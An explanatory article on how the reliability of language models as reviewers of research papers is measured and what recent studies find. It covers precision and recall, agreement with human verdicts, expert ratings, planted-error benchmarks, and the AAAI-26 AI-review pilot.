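# How reliable language models are as reviewers of essays, code and research

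## What an AI review is and how its reliability is measured

An AI review is an assessment of an essay, a computer program, a research paper or other work, written by a language model instead of a person. Language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from very large collections of text to produce new text in response to requests. Writers and programmers ask them for criticism before showing their work to anyone else, and scientific conferences have begun using them to review papers in bulk. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI conference AAAI-26 gave an AI review to each of the 22,977 papers in its full review round in autumn 2025. All the reviews together took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

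"AI reviewer" here means the model, its instructions and any tools, since changing any of these can change the review. A "criticism" is one claim about one fault in the work. Reliability depends on how many of the criticisms are right and how many of the work's real faults they identify. Neither can be judged from the review alone, because a mistaken criticism can be as fluent and specific as a sound one.

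### One review, step by step

The AAAI-26 system ran on OpenAI's GPT-5. In early trials, the model misread mathematical notation and table layouts when it had only the PDF. Biswas and colleagues therefore added a first step in which a text-recognition model rewrote the equations and tables as structured text, and they gave GPT-5 this version along with the PDF. Some authors and reviewers still complained of misread equations and tables. Such errors carry over into the review, where the model may make a logical objection to an equation that isn't in the paper.

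Length causes a related failure. A model can process only so much text at once, and when it reaches that limit, review software often condenses the earlier material into a summary, which loses detail. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues had 45 scientists rate AI and human reviews of papers from Nature journals. They blame the lost detail for the common mistake of claiming that a paper lacks something it contains. In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a paper on air pollution in China ignored a known bias in climate models, but the paper corrects for that bias with a calibration procedure that has its own numbered equation.

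The model receives the work along with instructions that set what counts as a fault, how many faults to report and what tone to use. Kim and colleagues asked for at most five criticisms, allowed the model to give none, and listed the criteria of the Nature journals in order of priority. Small changes in wording can matter a good deal. In an experiment in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), a model gave most papers an 8. When told to review as "the most critical reviewer on a top-tier program committee", it gave about 73% of them a 6.

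Some review systems also give the model tools. The AAAI-26 system made five separate passes over each paper, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The model could run Python code while checking the evaluations and the mathematics, and could search the web while judging significance. Its instructions restricted the search to published work, so it could miss a close rival that existed only as a preprint. Search can also yield false references, but a check of 1,356 citations in 100 of the reviews found only one error, a real paper credited to the wrong venue. The check established that the cited works exist, but not that they support the criticisms.

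The system then merged its findings into a draft, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported claims, and revised it. Good criticisms can be lost at this stage. When Biswas and colleagues ran the system on papers with deliberately inserted flaws, the significance pass caught 53% of the flaws meant for it, but the finished reviews included 45%.

An AI review is a list of criticisms, usually with advice and sometimes with a score. In the study by Kim and colleagues, for example, an AI reviewer criticized a method for simulating molecules. It claimed that a central calculation could fail when the training examples became too similar, and supported the claim with a sentence from the paper, the relevant lines of the authors' code and a warning from the software library's documentation. A reader can check all three pieces of evidence, but it is harder to verify how much the problem matters.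 People who commented on the AAAI-26 reviews often complained that the reviews dwelt on minor issues.

### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a paper has 8 known faults. An AI reviewer makes 10 criticisms, of which 6 are correct, and 4 of those 6 match known faults.

- Precision is the share of the criticisms that are correct: 6 / 10 = 0.6.
- Recall is the share of the known faults that the reviewer found: 4 / 8 = 0.5.
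- F1 combines the two in a kind of average that leans towards the lower figure: 2 × (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 + 0.5) ≈ 0.55.

The other 2 correct criticisms describe real faults that were not on the list, so they raise precision but not recall. The same review would score differently under other counting rules. If those 2 faults were added to the list, it would contain 10 faults, of which the reviewer found 6, and recall would rise to 0.6. If only criticisms that match the original list counted as correct, precision would drop to 0.4.

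*Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026), a study of 20 computer architecture submissions, uses the stricter rule and counts every AI comment that matches no human reviewer's concern as a false alarm. Valid comments can be counted as false alarms this way, because human reviews are incomplete. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) found that they leave out whole categories of problems and sometimes contradict each other, which means that some of their criticisms must be wrong. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who decided which comments were correct.

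F1 has its own drawback, which is that it gives false alarms and missed faults equal weight. On a benchmark by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5.4 had a precision of 94% and a recall of 27%, for an F1 of 41%. Qwen3.6-Plus had a higher F1, 44%, with a precision of 57% and a recall of 36%. An author with only one afternoon for revisions would probably still prefer GPT-5.4's list, because a smaller share of it would be false alarms.

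### Verdict agreement

The easiest test is to compare an AI reviewer's score or accept-or-reject decision with the human one. Conferences have published thousands of past decisions, so researchers can make this comparison without reading the reviews. Its main weakness is that it doesn't measure whether the reviewers' reasons agree or are correct. Two reviewers can reject the same paper for entirely different reasons, and one of them can be wrong about every detail.

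High agreement may not require judging the paper. In *Review Arcade* (2026), the best model's scores missed the human scores by 0.65 points on average, while guessing the same number for every paper missed by 0.68. Jin (2026), in *What Makes a Good AI Review?*, points out that on a set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, a system that rejects everything is as accurate as a coin flip. Most of the systems Jin tested gave no verdict, so one had to be inferred from the review's tone. The apparent effect of swapping the underlying model ranged from 46 to 96 percentage points, depending on who inferred the verdicts and by what rules.

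Human verdicts are a weak standard because reviewers often disagree about the same paper. The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, have twice sent about a tenth of their submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports the results for 2014. Of 166 papers, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they split on the remaining 43. One committee accepted 44 papers, and the other rejected half of those. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 2021, when the experiment was repeated with 882 papers. The committees split on 203 of them, or 23%. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time.

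Both percentages can be true because most submissions are rejected by both committees, which keeps the overall rate of disagreement low. The 2021 committees made 401 acceptances between them, and in 203 of those cases the other committee rejected the paper. Committees accepting papers at random, at the same rate, would have disagreed on 35% of submissions, so the actual committees did better than chance, though not by a wide margin. An AI reviewer that matched one committee's decisions perfectly would still disagree with the other on about half of the papers it accepted.

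Some of this disagreement is harmless. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the people in charge of the split papers what had happened, they said in 48% of their answers that the paper was borderline. In other cases, one committee had spotted an incorrect proof or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. Much of the rest is taste. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores, after adjusting for harsh and lenient reviewers, reflects opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share. They also found no correlation between accepted papers' scores and their citation counts seven years later.

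More recent data look similar. *The Review Lottery* (2026) simulates pairs of committees using review scores from 2017 to 2025 at ICLR, another machine-learning conference. With two reviewers per committee, the second committee would reject 31% to 48% of the papers the first accepted, depending on the year. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that across 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

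*APRES* (2026) found that repeated runs of the same model disagreed less often than human committees do. But a bad criterion can easily produce consistent decisions. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that would always agree because both choose papers by the number of references.

### Expert rating of single criticisms

A more direct test is to show each criticism to a specialist and ask whether it is right. Kim and colleagues asked whether each criticism was correct, then whether a correct criticism was significant, and then whether it came with enough evidence. This method measures precision, but rating 2,960 criticisms took 469 hours of expert time. It cannot identify what a review left out, because the specialists rate only the criticisms that were made.

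It also depends on the raters. Two scientists independently judged 908 of the criticisms, and on correctness they agreed 85.8% of the time. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.28, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The two figures look incompatible until one sees how lopsided the ratings were. Here are 100 invented criticisms with nearly the same statistics:

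| | Rater B: correct | Rater B: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: correct** | 82 | 7 |
| **Rater A: incorrect** | 7 | 4 |

The raters agree on 86 of the 100. But each of them calls 89 criticisms correct, and two people who handed out that many "correct" labels at random would agree on most items anyway. The expected rate is 0.89 × 0.89 + 0.11 × 0.11 = 0.8042. Kappa takes the agreement above that level and divides it by the most that was available:

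κ = (0.86 − 0.8042) / (1 − 0.8042) ≈ 0.28

If each rater had called half of the criticisms correct, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 86% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.72.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and many regard it as a defect. The raters may have said "correct" so often because most of the criticisms were correct. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* objects that kappa does not account for such expertise. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which assumes much less chance agreement when one class dominates. On their data, AC1 is 0.82.

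The low kappa is still a reason for caution. Of the 18 criticisms that at least one rater rejects in the invented table, both raters reject only 4. Ratings like these can support a rough estimate of overall precision, but a rater's judgement that one particular criticism is wrong deserves much less trust. The scientists agreed on significance only 59.9% of the time, so claims about the importance of AI criticisms are less well supported than claims about whether they are true.

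### Planted errors

Measuring recall requires a known list of faults, and one way to get such a list is to insert the faults deliberately. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, inserted 100 errors into 10 psychology papers and counted how many each system reported; the best single system found 71. Scoring must account for reviews that mention the right passage but describe the wrong problem. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) counts a hit only if the comment quotes roughly the altered text and a second language model then judges that the explanation identifies the same error, though model judges have biases of their own.

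The recall figure depends heavily on which errors the tester chose. Litvak's first batch was so basic that the models caught the errors immediately, so he made the test harder, mostly by deleting information from the papers instead of inserting mistakes. He also spread the errors evenly across his categories, although nobody knows how common each kind is in real papers. A system could therefore do well on this test and still be poor at finding the errors authors actually make.

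The test also doesn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers to get the 71 hits, and Litvak did not assess whether its other comments were right. Some may well describe faults that were in the papers before he planted the errors. The test favors long lists of comments, because a system limited to its five or ten most important comments may miss a planted error only because it reported more important problems instead.

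### Readers' preference

The remaining way to measure reliability is to ask the people who receive the reviews. In the AAAI-26 survey, which drew 5,834 responses from authors and committee members, AI reviews scored better than human ones on six of nine questions, including whether they accurately identified technical errors, but worse on whether they contained technical errors themselves. The survey was voluntary, and respondents knew which reviews were written by AI.

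Readers can also like a review for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) padded ten human reviews from NeurIPS 2022 with repetition and filler, increasing their average length from 268 words to 755. They showed each of 458 reviewers and senior reviewers either the original or the padded version of one review. The padded versions scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. Readers also rated them as covering more of what a review should cover, although the padding added no new information.

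Authors are also partial to favorable reviews, and rated those that recommended rejecting their own paper 1.4 points lower than those that recommended accepting it. The AI reviews at AAAI-26 made no recommendation, so authors may have resented them less, and authors were the group that preferred them most strongly.

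## Are the criticisms in AI reviews of research papers correct?

Most criticisms in AI reviews are correct. In the expert study by Kim and colleagues (May 2026), specialists accepted 82% to 86% of the criticisms from three leading models, compared with 92% from the best human reviewer of each paper. Five months later, King and Worthington reported in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (2026) that a newer model had about a third of the error rate of well-paid human experts. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the two teams defined an error differently and compared the models with different humans.

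### What the specialists accepted

Kim and colleagues wanted humans and models to review the same version of each paper. They found 82 suitable papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, 73 in *Nature Communications*. All had appeared online as preprints before review, and the journals later released the human reviews. Nearly half of the papers were in the physical sciences and the rest in biology and health. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the AI reviews. The models could open each paper's supplementary files and code and search the web, except for the publisher's own sites, where they might have found the human reviews.

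The 45 scientists rated reviews of papers in their own subfields. They counted a criticism as correct only if they agreed that the problem existed and that the reviewer had stated it clearly. They scored correct criticisms from 0 to 2 for significance, with 1 for small matters such as typos, and then checked whether the criticisms worth making had enough evidence. After rating all the reviews of a paper, each scientist picked its best and worst human reviewers.

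| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

A criticism passed all three tests if it was correct, scored the full 2 for significance and had enough evidence. GPT-5.2's criticisms were wrong 13.8% of the time, compared with 7.7% for the top-rated human, but a larger share of them passed all three tests. This is mostly because its correct criticisms were more often significant. Working back from the averages, roughly 72% of them earned full marks for significance, compared with about 57% of the top-rated human's. Claude and Gemini also did better than the top-rated human on all three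 tests combined, but their leads were smaller and could be due to chance.

These percentages come from lists of different lengths. The models could make at most five criticisms per review and averaged 4.2, while human reviews averaged 8.8 and one had 72. A human who adds a page of small corrections lowers the share of significant criticisms without making the review worse. The top-rated humans' criticisms passed all three tests 544 times, and GPT-5.2's did so 259 times (both totals count some criticisms twice, because two scientists rated them). The five-item limit probably raises the models' percentages, since a reviewer limited to five criticisms has reason to leave out typos, although Kim and colleagues call it a stricter bar for the models.

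The scientists also compared whole reviews, and here the best humans did better. GPT-5.2's review matched or beat the top-rated human's in 48.6% of comparisons, and the other two models' reviews did so in about 30%. GPT-5.2's review matched or beat the lowest-rated human's in 73.4%. Every AI criticism followed the same format, so the raters could probably tell which reviews came from models, which may have biased them for or against those reviews.

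### Typical mistakes, and one strength

The scientists left 260 comments on weaknesses of the AI reviews. The most common complaint, made in 54 of them, was that the model did not know what is normal in the field. For example, GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper from CERN did not give enough detail about its simulations and curve fitting for outsiders to reproduce the result. The expert agreed that the details were missing but called the criticism irrelevant. Experiments at CERN keep this material internal and release it only in exceptional cases, so nobody expects it in a paper.

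An outsider might agree with the model that the field ought to publish more, but that objection applies to the whole field, and one research team can do little about it. The case also shows that the line between "incorrect" and "unimportant" can be blurry. Kim and colleagues list ignorance of field norms among the three main sources of incorrect criticisms, though they also note that such criticisms are usually accurate by the general standards of science. Two raters could easily disagree about which label fits the CERN objection.

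Another 37 comments were about claims that a paper lacked something it contained, like the objection to the air pollution paper described earlier. These mistakes are easier to deal with than mistakes about norms, because an author can refute them by pointing to a page.

The models did best at tedious work. Of 132 comments on strengths, 45 praised their checking of statistics and methods, and 28 praised them for reading the code. In a paper that used neural networks to describe electrons in solids, GPT-5.2 found that a central formula in the main text treated electrons of opposite spin separately, while the algorithm appeared to use the same term twice. It then read the code and found that the software supported more than one arrangement, so a reader could not tell which one had produced the results. No other reviewer of the paper had checked this. The expert was impressed and admitted that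 they don't regularly read code because it takes too long.

### The comparison with paid experts

King and Worthington looked for the strongest human reviews available to compare with AI reviews. They used 124 manuscripts that university faculty had sent to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to review drafts before journal submission. The experts had written 134 reviews of these manuscripts between 2019 and 2026. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high. King directs the institute that developed rapidPeer, which the paper discloses.

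*AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a comparison of human peer reviews with reviews by Claude Opus 4.8. Claude reviewed each manuscript under two conditions, one with the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools, and the other with a purpose-written prompt and web search, which it used an average of 12.4 times per review. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then judged the AI reviews against the human ones. It first decided which of seven areas, including methods, framing and sources, applied to the manuscript. It then ranked the two reviews overall and in each of those areas, and scored each from 0 to 10. It made every comparison twice, with the order of the reviews reversed the second time, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

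The AI review won 132 of the 134 pairs, and in the other two GPT-5.5 changed its answer when the order of the reviews changed. King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs in every area. GPT-5.5 made the overall ranking from the reviews alone, so a fluent but false criticism could have helped a review win. The result hardly changed when King and Worthington also gave GPT-5.5 the manuscripts.

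Three former editors of leading journals also judged ten random pairs each, without knowing that a model had written one review in every pair. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments, but they had not read the manuscripts. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that editors in that position cannot evaluate a review's scientific depth. They could tell whether a criticism sounded serious and useful, but would often have been unable to tell whether it was true.

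Li also objects to having one model judge another, arguing that models think alike. King and Worthington anticipated part of this problem and rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews kept their advantage after this change, and also in a comparison of reviews of similar length. But rewriting a review's style doesn't change which criticisms the reviewer chose. If Claude and GPT tend to pick out the same problems, GPT may still rate Claude's list as more convincing than a human's.

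EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports more direct evidence on correctness, from a separate check of the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. King and Worthington found errors in 57 of 1,039 assessments of AI claims (5.5%) and in 152 of 956 assessments of human claims (15.9%). A claim counted as wrong when the manuscript contained evidence against it. Claims the manuscript could not settle stayed in the total but did not count as errors. The AI reviews used in this check were those Claude had written without tools. The AI reviews contained no fabricated sources.

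*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects further objections from readers of King and Worthington's appendix. They say that almost all the manuscripts were quantitative, that a language model drew up the areas of comparison, and that the editors may have lacked expertise in the papers' subjects. King and Worthington describe their sample as ranging from statistical studies to purely qualitative work, but that range could include very little qualitative work. Erz agrees that models can review well, and gets feedback on papers from one before showing them to colleagues. King and Worthington say that extending their result beyond rapidPeer and the social sciences would take more evidence.

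### Why the two studies disagree

The table below shows both sets of error rates. The rows for Kim and colleagues give the share of criticisms that the scientists did not accept as correct.

| Study | Reviewer | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Top-rated human | 7.7% |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 13.8% |
| Kim and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.3% |
| Kim and colleagues | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 18.1% |
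| Kim and colleagues | Lowest-rated human | 20.9% |
| King and Worthington | Paid human expert | 15.9% |
| King and Worthington | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |

The two studies' results differ partly because they compared the AI with different human reviewers. Kim and colleagues mainly compared it with the best of up to three reviewers of each paper, whom the scientists picked after seeing all the reviews. King and Worthington compared it with whichever expert had reviewed the manuscript. Their human error rate of 15.9% falls between the rates for Kim and colleagues' best and worst reviewers. It is also close to a figure from AI conferences, where *ReviewScore* found that 15.2% of the weaknesses listed in reviews rested on incorrect premises. If Kim and colleagues had compared GPT-5.2 with an ordinary human reviewer, the two would probably have been about equally correct.

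The models' own error rates were 14% to 18% in Kim and colleagues' study and 5.5% in King and Worthington's. Much of this difference probably comes from how each study defined an error. The CERN objection would have passed King and Worthington's check, since the manuscript did omit the details. So would a criticism that the manuscript could neither confirm nor refute. Kim and colleagues' scientists could reject a criticism based on their knowledge of the field, and could also mark it down for being unclear. It makes sense to read the 5.5% as the rate at which the AI reviews contradicted the manuscript, and the 14% to 18% as the rate at which a specialist would reject a criticism.

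The result also depends on who rates the criticisms. Kim and colleagues later built a benchmark in which a language model applies their three tests, and 88.9% of GPT-5.2's criticisms passed, compared with 60.0% when scientists judged them. The benchmark covers 78 papers and may not have used exactly the same reviews, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 29 points. Specialists could rate King and Worthington's reviews under Kim and colleagues' rules to measure how much the rater and the definition each affect the result.

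Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than any model in the expert study and may make fewer mistakes. On the benchmark, GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-5.2, with 93.8% of its criticisms passing, but Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly worse than Opus 4.5, at 71.5% against 75.5%. Newer versions don't improve consistently enough to assume that using a newer Claude explains the whole difference.

The papers under review also differed. Kim and colleagues gave their models long scientific manuscripts, often with dozens of supplementary and code files, and attribute many of the mistaken claims that something was missing to the volume of material. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed a single social science manuscript with its figures and tables. That is an easier reading task, so it would not be surprising if it led to fewer mistakes of this kind. No one has yet given the same model both sorts of paper under the same rules, so the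 size of the effect is unknown.

Tools cannot explain the lower error rate in King and Worthington's check, because the model that wrote those reviews had none. Tools may even add errors, since every extra file is another thing to misread. The five-item cap cannot explain the difference either, because it applied to the models with higher error rates, and a cap should reduce errors by letting a model drop its weakest points. In practice, a cap may make little difference to precision. When Kim and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's limit from 5 criticisms to 15, the average number per paper doubled to about 7, and the share that passed the model judge's tests rose slightly, to 95.5%.

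### AI reviews in use at a conference

The AAAI-26 pilot tested AI reviews on papers submitted to the conference. Each paper received at least two human reviews and a clearly labeled AI review, which did not replace any of the human ones. Senior committee members could read the AI review when deciding which papers would go on to a second phase, and authors whose papers advanced could reply to it. The organizers ran 30% of the papers through the system's five passes and inspected the output by hand before processing the rest. A final automated check screened the reviews for problems such as revealing the authors' names, and a person examined its critical findings.

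To test whether the five passes were worthwhile, Biswas and colleagues used a language model to insert 783 weaknesses into the source files of papers accepted at the previous year's conference. Each weakness belonged to one of the five areas the system examines, and the researchers kept a change only if the altered paper still compiled.

| Area of the planted weakness | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
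|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

The extra passes clearly help a model find more, but they may also have produced more false alarms, which the test did not count.

The survey is the only part of the pilot that covers false alarms, and it records only people's impressions. On a five-point scale, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points better than human reviews at identifying technical errors, but 0.22 points worse on containing technical errors of their own and 0.11 points worse on including wrong or unhelpful suggestions.

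These answers are compatible. A reviewer who checks every equation will find more mistakes but also misread more equations. A reviewer who writes that the experiments are unconvincing is unlikely to make a technical error, but gives the authors little they can use. Kim and colleagues found the same combination using a different method. Their models were correct less often than the best humans but raised something significant more often.

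About 47% of committee members agreed that the AI review had found problems that a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49% agreed that it had missed points that a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said that it had changed their view of the paper. This could be because the criticisms were unpersuasive, or because they were correct but about things that don't determine whether a paper is good.

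Some evidence supports the second reading. The AI reviews' worst result in the survey was for overemphasizing minor issues, where they did 0.38 points worse than human reviews. The most frequent complaint in the written comments was that the AI reviews judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (Jiang, 2026) examined where in a paper the criticisms come from, using 2,000 papers from four AI and language technology conferences. Recent GPT and Claude models drew about half or more of the weaknesses they listed from the appendix, often from technical details far from the paper's main contribution. Human reviewers drew 8.4% of theirs from the appendix. The pattern was the same whether the models ran in a web chat, in a coding tool or directly through their programming interface.

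This is hard to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' finding that the models' correct criticisms were *more* significant than those of the best human reviewers. Different instructions may explain the discrepancy. Kim and colleagues allowed only five criticisms and told the models to apply the reviewing criteria of the Nature journals. The AAAI-26 system merged the findings of five separate passes, and respondents complained about the length of its reviews. Models seem to choose reasonably well when a limit stops them from listing everything, as they otherwise do. The field could also matter, since most of the evidence for nitpicking comes from computer science conferences, where appendices are long.

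Trivial criticisms are a bigger burden on authors at a journal than they were at AAAI-26. Li points out that journals require authors to answer every comment, while AAAI-26 did not require them to answer the AI review. Li has seen an AI review with more than 30 bullet points. Even if all of them were correct, answering them could take days and barely change the paper.

### Comparisons at journals

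Studies at individual journals have produced conflicting results, including two from 2026 that King and Worthington summarize. Rajakumar and colleagues compared reviews of 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, a general medical journal, and found that human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. Zancanaro and colleagues asked two editors to rate reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal without knowing who had written each review. The editors rated the reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria.

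One team examined the substance and range of the criticisms, while the other asked editors how good the reviews were. Editors can rate a review highly because it is clear, courteous and well organized, even if it covers fewer issues. This is consistent with a study that Li cites, by Lemberger and colleagues (2026), in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness.

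Li concludes from such results that authors and reviewers generally don't rate AI reviews as better than human ones. Li acknowledges that the AAAI-26 survey is a large exception, because authors there preferred the AI reviews on most questions. The human reviews may have been weaker at AAAI-26, which had to recruit more than 28,000 committee members, nearly three times as many as the year before. Authors at a conference short of experienced reviewers may be comparing the AI with a rushed, inexperienced reviewer, while authors at a selective journal may be comparing it with a specialist chosen by an editor.

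Length can also make a reviewer look more perceptive. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports that AI reviews covered more of human reviewers' concerns than another individual human did, but that most of this advantage disappeared after adjusting for length. King and Worthington's AI reviews kept their advantage in a comparison at similar length, but that test measured which review a judge preferred, not how many of another reviewer's concerns it covered.

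### When reviewers repeat each other

If an author is unsure about a criticism and asks a second model, agreement between the two models is less informative than agreement between two human reviewers, who usually notice different things. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of criticisms of the same paper, and counted a match when both were the same complaint about the same part of the paper. Pairs from two AI reviewers matched 21% of the time and pairs from two humans about 3%, even though the three models came from different companies.

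The overlap was higher between AI reviews than between human reviews partly because the AI reviews made fewer criticisms. If two reviewers each make 9 criticisms and agree on 2, they have 2 matches among 81 possible pairs, or 2.5%. If they each make 4 and agree on 2, they have 2 matches among 16, or 12.5%. Human reviews in the study averaged about 9 criticisms and AI reviews about 4, so the models would have had a higher overlap even if they had agreed on the same number of points. But the number of criticisms doesn't explain the whole gap. With lists of 4, an overlap of 21% implies three or four matching pairs, which could be most of the list. Among the humans, only about a quarter of one reviewer's criticisms appeared in another's review.

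Adding more models brings diminishing returns. One AI reviewer made about 27% of the criticisms that a human reviewer had made, about as many as a second human would. Three together made 46%. Three independent attempts at 27% would be expected to reach about 61%, although some human criticisms are probably hard for any model to make. The three models commented on the parts of the paper that 83% of the human criticisms were about, but they often objected to something else there.

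An AI criticism is not much more likely to be correct when a human has made it too. About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no human counterpart, and the scientists judged 81.8% of these correct, compared with 84.4% of those a human had also made. That difference is small enough to be chance. The criticisms that only a model had made were somewhat less likely to be highly significant, at 58% against 64%. So authors have little reason to dismiss a criticism because only the AI raised it. The same complaint from three models is also weaker evidence than three separate opinions would be.

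Human reviewers now use these models too, and reviews at some conferences have grown more alike. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, had a language model extract the criticisms from reviews and group those that described the same problem. The overlap between two reviews of the same paper is the number of problems they share, divided by the number in the review that raised fewer. At ICLR, average overlap rose from 12.0% in the 2026 round to 21.3% in the 2027 round, whose reviews became public in autumn 2026. The average number of shared problems rose from 0.61 to 1.10.

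Over that year, the number of different problems in a set of three reviews fell from 19.9 to 19.0, even though the average number of criticisms per review rose slightly, from 7.2 to 7.3. A third reviewer added 5.46 new problems, down from 6.12. Most criticisms still came from only one reviewer, so the loss of coverage is modest so far, though it is large for a single year.

Gusev used a detector of AI-written text to see whether the models were responsible. In the two latest ICLR rounds, pairs of reviews that the detector flagged overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than pairs of unflagged reviews of the same paper. To test whether part of this difference came from a shared AI style making criticisms easier to match, Gusev had a model rewrite human reviews from before ChatGPT while keeping their points. Overlap rose by less than one percentage point. The detector also doesn't seem to pick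 out people who make common criticisms anyway, because in reviews from 2020 to 2022, before ChatGPT, those with the highest detector scores overlapped less than the others.

The detector cannot show how a reviewer used a model. It also flags about 40% of human reviews that a model only polished, and it surely misses some AI-written ones. If overlap had risen in all pairs of reviews only as much as it did in the unflagged pairs, from 10.8% to 14.5%, the total rise at ICLR would have been 3.7 points instead of 9.3. Gusev leaves open how much of the rise among unflagged reviews comes from AI use that leaves no trace in the text. For example, the detector would not flag a review if the reviewer asked a model what was wrong with the paper and then wrote up the answer in their own words.

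## Which errors AI reviewers miss, and what their scores are worth

Researchers test what AI reviewers miss by planting errors in papers or collecting papers that their authors have withdrawn. In one test from 2026, two older models found 12% of the planted errors. In another, GPT-5.5 found 72% with the help of a purpose-built review system. Models' scores are harder to use, because some models approve nearly every paper and others recommend major changes to nearly all of them. However, the newest models seem to rank papers at least as well as a single human reviewer does.

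### What makes a planted error fair

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to ICLR. Most were contradictions of the kind created by changing a speed-up from 2.25-fold to 2.5-fold in the abstract but not in the results.

A reviewer can detect the error because the results still contain the true figure. If the tester had changed the figure in both places, the paper would have been consistent and no reviewer could have objected. The change also has to matter, because a new value for a number that the paper never uses again looks like a typo and may not be an error at all.

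Language models write most of these errors, so people have to check that the errors are real. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Gemini 3 Flash wrote the errors and Claude Sonnet 4.6 filtered out the harmless ones. The researchers then examined 40 of the remaining errors by hand and judged 33 to be real, 5 ambiguous and 2 not errors at all. A reviewer could lose marks on the other seven for reading the paper correctly. The marking needs checking too. Alharbi checked 63 of the model judge's decisions and agreed with 92.1% of them.

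Even a fair test covers only part of a reviewer's job. Li accepts that AI is good at spotting errors, but objects that a recent study with errors planted in clinical trials has little in common with ordinary review in the life sciences. Unlike a contradiction between two numbers, many of the questions reviewers argue about have no definite answer.

### Two older models and an instruction to verify

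Alharbi tested Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, two open-weight models (anyone can download them) that read images as well as text. Both finished training before the papers came out, so neither could have seen them. Given an ordinary request for a review, the models found 12.1% of the errors.

The models did best on errors that a reader can catch within one sentence. Pixtral-Large caught about two thirds of the invalid statistical claims, such as calling a result significant at p = 0.08 when the usual cutoff is 0.05. Numbers that contradicted another part of the paper were harder to catch. Working from the text alone, Pixtral-Large found 36% of these and Qwen found 1%. Neither model caught any reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls with depth in a paper whose tables show it rising.

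Both models found fewer errors when they were given a paper's figures as well as its text. Pixtral-Large's detection rate fell from 18% to 14% and Qwen's from 11% to 6%, even though nine of the errors were visible only in the figures. Neither model reliably checked claims against the figures they described. Half of the text-only reviews described figures that the models had never received, despite instructions to write "not assessable" in that case.

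Alharbi then added a sentence telling the models to compare the abstract's numbers with the results and tables, compare claims about figures with the images, and check that references to figures and tables fit their content. Detection rose to 22.2%, a large gain for one sentence, though the models still missed most of the errors. Alharbi recommends the instruction as the default wherever models assist with reviews. But it names the comparisons that would expose many of the planted errors, so the gain on other kinds of error could be smaller. The detection rates also don't count false alarms, and a model that is looking for contradictions may report some that don't exist.

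### What newer models find

Newer models do much better with just a single prompt. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* tested models on errors planted in 24 papers from eight fields, including genomics, econometrics and particle physics. GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of the errors and Claude Opus 4.7 found 54.3%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model, found only 14.7%.

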